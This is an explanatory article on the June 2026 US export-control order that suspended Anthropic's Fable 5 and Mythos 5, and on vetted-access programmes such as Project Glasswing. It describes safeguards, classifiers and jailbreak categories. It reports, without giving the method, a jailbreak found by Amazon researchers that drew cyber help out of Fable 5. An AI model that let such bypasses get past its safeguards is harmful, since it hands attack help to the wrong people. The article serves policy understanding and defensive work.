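# Government-ordered suspension of a frontier AI model and the partial return of access to trusted partners

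## What a frontier model is and how access to it is controlled

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two artificial intelligence (AI) models that the American company Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls in return for commitments from Anthropic, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

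The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. The news article *Fable's Return and Fallout* claims more broadly that no government intervention had previously led to the suspension of general access to a model. The law firm's claim is safer because it covers only American export law.

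### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and which models qualify changes within months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and said that a wider release of such abilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards. By 26 June its rival OpenAI had reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new model matched Mythos Preview on a cybersecurity benchmark while writing about a third as much text. OpenAI ran that comparison itself, so it is weak evidence that the two models are exactly equal, but it suggests that no model stays ahead of its rivals for long.

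Most of the official concern is about cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. A model that is good at finding vulnerabilities helps system owners repair them and helps criminals break in. Anthropic wrote in its launch post of 9 June that Mythos-class models (Mythos Preview and others at its level) can make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. Anthropic has commercial reasons to call its models powerful, but the US government was worried too. On 2 June, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directing agencies to prioritise the defence of federal computer systems within 30 days and to design a voluntary framework for examining new models before release. CBS News, in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework,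 official says*, linked the concern to these models' ability to find long-overlooked flaws in crucial systems.

The official terms "covered frontier model" and "Covered Models" have different meanings. Trump's executive order defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. In the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic, "Covered Models" refers only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

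### Hosted access and published weights

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy. A customer types a request into a website, or the customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another. The provider's computers run the model and return the answer.

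This is why a provider can switch a model off for everyone within hours, without any customer's cooperation, by no longer processing requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day and kept its other models running. The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all users because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

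A shutdown affects more than the provider's own website, because customers also reach Anthropic's models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and many companies build them into their own tools. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that sales platforms, coding environments and autonomous agents might be sending requests to a suspended model, in some cases because the software adopts the newest model automatically. A business could therefore lose a working tool on 12 June without having chosen to use Fable 5. Access also returned more slowly than it was cut off, with Anthropic restoring Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and the cloud services following later.

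Hosting also lets a provider make finer adjustments, such as changing the safeguards for every user at once, sending certain requests to a weaker model, or keeping records of use. Anthropic, for example, requires all traffic on its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these controls. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run them without the developer's servers and pass them on. A government can forbid the developer to distribute more copies, but the developer cannot disable those already in circulation. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 this way on 16 June, four days after the order against Anthropic, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

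A competitor can also copy some of a hosted model's ability through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale distillation attempts, and it built defences against them into Fable 5. Shutting down the original model later would not affect a model already trained on its answers.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

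A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers use several together because each one sometimes fails. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Finally, the provider monitors for patterns of misuse across many conversations.

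Companies handle flagged content differently. When a Fable 5 classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 check the answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation, and the user does not see the answer if the review finds it disallowed.

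Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes miss dangerous ones. A developer who wants to miss fewer dangerous requests must usually block more harmless ones. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's classifiers to lean heavily towards blocking. Mistakes happen partly because a hospital's security team and an extortionist may use the same words to ask for the same flaw in the same program. OpenAI tries to tell such users apart by reviewing activity across an account. A developer can also verify who users are first, and give the more sensitive abilities only to those who pass.

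A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, often by putting a request in an unusual way. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one step of an intrusion but be blocked at the next, whereas one with a universal jailbreak would get help with most of the steps. The companies' definitions differ slightly. Anthropic measures breadth by the range of harmful behaviours a technique unlocks, while OpenAI defines universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across many prompts or contexts.

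The breadth of a jailbreak is also an incomplete measure of its danger, since one that unlocks a single behaviour may be trivial or serious. Anthropic therefore separates minor jailbreaks, which unlock only requests that its classifiers block as a precaution, from narrow ones that unlock something harmful. Anthropic, whose product was at issue, judges every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

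Anthropic wrote that complete resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any model. Before the launch, it paid outside researchers to look for weaknesses. They found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Someone was therefore almost certain to find some jailbreak, but the industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious one had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic pointed out that governments also had no agreed standard for when to act.

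### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch post and Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted defenders in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that protect important software. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier intervenes.

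A provider can make further versions from the same weights. Anthropic planned one for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards kept.

The shared model is a good reason to take any bypass of Fable 5 seriously. If the public and restricted products run on the same weights, only the safeguards keep the general public from using abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. A government that doubts those safeguards has grounds to treat the public product as if it were the restricted one. Anthropic replied that the reported technique had released none of the abilities specific to Mythos, but this does not resolve the concern that another bypass could.

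### Levels of access and who can change them

A hosted model can have one of three levels of access. When it is suspended, no customer can use it. Under restricted release, only users approved by the developer, the government or both can use it. Under general availability, any customer who accepts the provider's terms can use it. Two versions of one model can have different levels of access. Between 26 and 30 June, for example, Mythos 5 was back in restricted release while Fable 5 remained suspended.

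A trusted partner is an organisation approved to use a model under restricted release, and who approves it varies. Anthropic ran Project Glasswing itself and planned to add members in consultation with the US government. When Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, the government gave the approval. Trump's executive order provides for developers and officials to choose partners together.

A developer can decide on its own to move a model between access levels. Anthropic did so when it held back Mythos Preview in April and when it put Fable 5 on general release in June. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic itself decided to launch the model.

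A developer can also limit a release because a government asks it to. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 on 26 June, giving it first to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number at about 20. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. It is hard to judge from outside how freely a company can refuse. OpenAI called it a request, but it agreed while its main competitor's models were under an export-control order, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated".

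When the government orders a suspension, the developer no longer decides the terms of access to its model. Anthropic publicly disputed the evidence on 12 June but complied, and from then on it could not lawfully restore the old terms by itself. The Commerce Department used export controls, not the executive order Trump had issued ten days earlier. Trump had stated in that order that its section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, and he had left government departments' existing legal powers unchanged.

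Several export-control terms recur in the dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls within the Commerce Department. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item abroad or release it to a foreign person. A deemed export, as BIS explains in *Deemed exports*, is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so sharing it with an engineer on a work visa in California can count as an export. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence for a stated activity.

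The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and that nobody is legally required to follow its advice.

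### Timeline

The White House was preparing its voluntary testing framework during the same months. Officials completed it by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* that OpenAI had submitted its new model, Astra, for review.

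| Date (2026) | Event | Bearing on access |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release, by the developer's decision |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order on advanced AI | No immediate change; agencies have 60 days to design a voluntary framework |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | General availability for Fable 5, restricted release for Mythos 5 |
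| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models | Anthropic suspends both worldwide |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Restricted release for Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays suspended |
| 26 June | OpenAI begins its preview of GPT-5.6 | Restricted release, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department withdraws the controls | Anthropic may restore Fable 5 |
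| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | General availability, first on Anthropic's own services |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | General availability |
| Early August | The administration finalises its testing framework | Voluntary review before release, under unpublished standards |
| September | Altman says that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review | Voluntary review, with no duty to publish the results |

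## Project Glasswing and the restriction of a model to vetted users

Two months before the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic was already choosing who could use a frontier model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, said it had no plans to release the model to the public, and gave a group of technology companies and software maintainers access to it through Project Glasswing.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

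Anthropic gave its reasons in the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It judged that the model, Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of flaws in a few weeks that were unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had patched the flaws in all three programs by the time Anthropic described them.

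Attacks of this kind used to require rare expertise. Anthropic was waiting for stronger safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less capable model. On 2 June it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. An official who read both statements had good reason to want outside evidence about the safeguards, because Anthropic's position had changed so much in so short a time.

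### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The best independent evidence about the model comes from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute averaged the results of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens (short pieces of text used to measure a model's work).

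The second test was closer to a real intrusion. The institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the attack on the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and on the second in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

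These networks were easier to attack than most real targets. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say how it would perform against strong defenses. The results support Anthropic's claim of a large advance, though they provide less evidence about the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software.

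It is also unclear how far ahead Anthropic was. In February, the institute had estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, with standard safeguards for general use. The model scored below the newer Mythos version, but OpenAI had come fairly close within weeks.

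### Forty, fifty or two hundred members

Published counts of Glasswing's members differ mainly because they refer to different dates. In April, Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that over 40 other organisations also had access. It later put the total at "roughly 50". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) gives the common figure of about 40, which is slightly low, perhaps because it leaves out the launch partners.

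| Date (2026) | Organisations | Model | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more, some 200 in total | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after working with industry and the US government |
| 26 June | About 100 | Mythos 5 | US government |

The June expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries, but each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting, so fewer than 200 may have had working access at first. The government's list of 26 June concerned a different model, and Mythos Preview stayed online throughout the suspension.

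Public bodies were among the users. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that the US National Security Agency was testing the model in April, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". In June the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

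### How Anthropic vets and supervises users

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members could use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software, test compiled programs and simulate attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay.

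Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, but until October it gave them only reduced safeguards on weaker models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programs (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), divides users into three tiers and sets out more detailed rules than anything the company published about Glasswing in April.

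| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

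An individual applicant must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence that the team is genuine, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and requires background checks on users. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without needing new approval for the models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

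Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients needs further approval. Members must normally let Anthropic store their conversations so it can check for misuse. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days.

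Anthropic tested its safeguards at each tier by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) pointed out that this is about the model's success rate with no safeguards. At the higher tiers, protection against misuse therefore depends almost entirely on choosing the right users and monitoring what they do.

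### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI opened its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and expanded it a week after Glasswing began. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, and said it wanted to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear criteria and increasingly automated identity checks.

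By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated with a publicly known flaw in a common web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit, while the version for approved defenders wrote one for a test server but declined a request to attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, built the attack and tried it on a local test server. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. OpenAI was therefore restricting a permissive version of a model that the public already had, whereas Anthropic in April was restricting the model itself. Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's method in June, when it released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5.

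Applicants describe their organisation, their security work and the workspace they will use. OpenAI says in its application guidance that approval is not automatic and that a purchase does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved organisations may use the models only for internal work and may not resell access. OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it more discretion than its talk of objective criteria suggests. In April, Axios cited an unnamed source as saying that government applicants go through the same vetting as companies. OpenAI was also briefing the United States' closest intelligence allies that month.

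OpenAI's programme grew faster than Glasswing. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, again for approved users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reported that, by early September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval under Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber defence service. The $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, for users such as water utilities and community banks.

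### The head start for defenders

The main argument for restricted release is that defenders can fix their software before attackers get an equally good model. A fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs the update, so a few well-chosen members can in principle protect many people outside the programme. The advantage is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

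There is good evidence that members found flaws. Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The update also reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as serious.

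Repairs were much slower. Of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic noted that most were still within the usual 90 days for a repair and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The later figures are larger but harder to interpret. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Those figures come from only 33 survey reports, and organisations sorted their findings differently. Developers had released more than 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande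 l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, or about 7% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic and its partners had counted.

The security company VulnCheck was more critical in November. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic, of which 7,349 were public and only 217 were marked as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 reports. VulnCheck's count appears to cover open-source scans and not members' repairs to their own code, which would explain much of the gap between 217 and 9,300. Even by the higher figure, most known flaws had no patch. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October, when it launched a new defence programme, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

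Slow repair weakens the head-start argument, because an attacker with a later model can look for the same unpatched flaws. Cost may weaken it too. The UK institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving as its token budget grew. The writer Drew Breunig, quoted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), concluded that defenders would have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. A large software company can probably afford that more easily than a volunteer project.

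### Objections to private selection

Organisations outside Glasswing could face better-equipped attackers but could not scan their own programs with Mythos Preview. They did benefit when a member repaired software they also used. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In August, Anthropic tried to narrow the gap by offering Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products and providing $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

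Choosing who gets access also gives a company power over its customers and their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security firm with the model could offer its clients something a rival without it could not. Anthropic had commercial ties to several launch partners, including the cloud companies that sell its models. Selecting those companies is easy to defend on security grounds because they also run software that much of the internet depends on, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic had weighed them against other candidates. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run this work.

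Every additional member also adds a way for the model's abilities to leak, because an employee could misuse an account or an intruder could steal one. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting user numbers and requiring access keys to be replaced every seven days. But an intruder who took over a Red Team account would meet few automatic blocks, and Anthropic would have to notice the misuse in stored conversations. Some organisations are exempt from storage, which makes such misuse harder to investigate.

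## How the order of 12 June 2026 shut down two models worldwide

Some American officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners before it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) summarises Washington Post reporting on the dispute. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos Preview. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

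The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the idea predated the jailbreak report that prompted the order, and that report mainly affected when the order came.

### The launch and Amazon's warning

Anthropic had told officials the launch date several times and they had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic. The officials' lack of objection did not amount to formal approval, because no law required Anthropic to seek approval and the voluntary testing framework did not yet exist.

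Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that same week and found a way to get cybersecurity help that the model's safeguards should have blocked. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion committed since 2023, and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned it on Thursday 11 June, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other companies'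 frontier models.

It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. According to Politico's source, cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials to raise alarms on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe their evidence.

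### Friday 12 June

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official, in Axios |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

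*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the letter. On Axios' timeline, however, the deadline applied to the earlier telephone demand and expired almost three hours before the letter came. Anthropic then took more than four hours to switch the models off.

Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to act before using its legal powers, and that Anthropic did not withdraw the models. They disagree about how much warning the company had. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of requests, and that Bessent had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. The Anthropic source said the government mentioned a "national security threat" in the 1 pm call but gave no details. Amodei and his colleagues answered that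 the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could produce the same results.

In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when officials had first raised the concern with Anthropic (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the company had received the facts behind the concern and a chance to fix the problem.

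Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's later, fuller account of Lutnick's part. According to the official, Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June at President Trump's direction and told him that the problem needed a quick solution and that a letter imposing export controls was coming. After reading the letter, Amodei called back and said that it effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account comes from one unnamed official, three weeks after the event, but it suggests that the worldwide shutdown was not an accident of drafting.

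### What the letter required

Lutnick addressed the letter to Amodei. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted its central sentence in a report that News Times also published as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license", which officials grant case by case, before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model. Until further notice, the requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person" wherever located, so it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

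Export law uses several terms for the ways a controlled item can reach a foreigner, and the letter covered them all. The examples below apply those terms to a hosted model.

| Term | Usual meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | A customer in Paris uses Fable 5 |
| Re-export | Sending it from one foreign country to another | A French company shares its access with a branch in Japan |
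| In-country transfer | Passing it to a different user within one foreign country | A German company lets a German supplier use its account |
| Deemed export | Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States | An Indian engineer in California uses Mythos 5 |
| Deemed re-export | Releasing it abroad to a national of a third country | A Brazilian employee of a London bank uses Fable 5 |

These examples hold only if using a model remotely counts as receiving a controlled item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that the department assumed this in the letter, although it had previously told companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. That difference is central to the later legal dispute.

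Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and warned of civil and criminal penalties, but he did not say why the restrictions were necessary. His letter cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but contained no technical findings about Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had no written account from the government of the fault it needed to fix. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one potential jailbreak, although it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

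Anthropic's public statement described the letter as an order to suspend access by foreign nationals. Formally, the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving them access. On 12 June this had the same effect as a suspension order, because Anthropic had no licence and the requirement took effect at once.

### Why a rule about foreign persons stopped everyone

The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans inside the United States, but to keep serving them lawfully, the company would have had to separate them from all other users that evening.

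Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking connections from abroad, because the rule also covered foreign persons inside the United States. Anthropic already barred use of its products from China, and a provider can often estimate a customer's location from an internet connection, but neither the connection nor a payment card establishes citizenship. American export regulations do not count permanent residents and some refugees as foreign persons, so some people without a US passport could have kept their access, but Anthropic would have needed immigration documents to identify them.

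Anthropic had no reliable way to check any of this in real time, and it says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Even its later programme for vetted security users aims to process the simplest applications in two days.

Sales through cloud platforms and other companies' products made the task harder, because Anthropic may know which company pays but not who types the request. It would have needed each reseller and business customer to check its users too, and block anyone who failed.

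Applying for licences was no quicker. The law firm Steptoe explained that Anthropic would somehow have had to obtain them for all the foreign nationals who used the models. Until it did, each answer sent to one of those users could have been a breach, with the penalties Lutnick had threatened. Even a good filter would have made errors that left the company exposed. Switching off both models was the only way to remove the risk immediately.

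This reasoning is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Only a few Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, and Anthropic knew who they were, so it could in principle have asked each one to restrict the model to Americans. But that would have taken longer than an evening, and the rule also covered many of Anthropic's own engineers, who were foreign nationals. When the government restored some partners' access two weeks later, it exempted their foreign employees so that nobody had to sort users by nationality.

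### The reasons each side gave

In its statement on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic said it would comply, apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. Its main objection was that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used commercial product. The company wrote that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

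The Commerce Department declined to comment. The first detailed public defence came the next day from David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology and formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and issued the controls reluctantly after he refused. Sacks hoped Anthropic would fix the model quickly and return it to general release. He also denied that the controls were linked to Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping US order* quotes him as writing that the administration was "frankly bewildered" that Anthropic had not wanted to comply.

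An administration official gave Axios a reason beyond this jailbreak, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the government first, so that officials could strengthen the country's defences. This partly answers Anthropic's objection, since a rule for the most capable models would not halt every launch. But the rule would apply to each rival that reached Mythos's level, and if no model can resist every jailbreak, any of them could face the same order.

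Officials had some grounds for acting fast. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class abilities were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and a company with a product on sale should not be the only judge of whether a flaw in those safeguards matters. A provider can also restore a hosted model if the alarm proves false, but the damage from a cyberattack may last. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, agreed with the administration and called the models' potential reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". These points support a brief pause for testing, but they do not explain why the order covered allied countries and foreign staff as well as adversaries, or why the letter left out the technical reasons.

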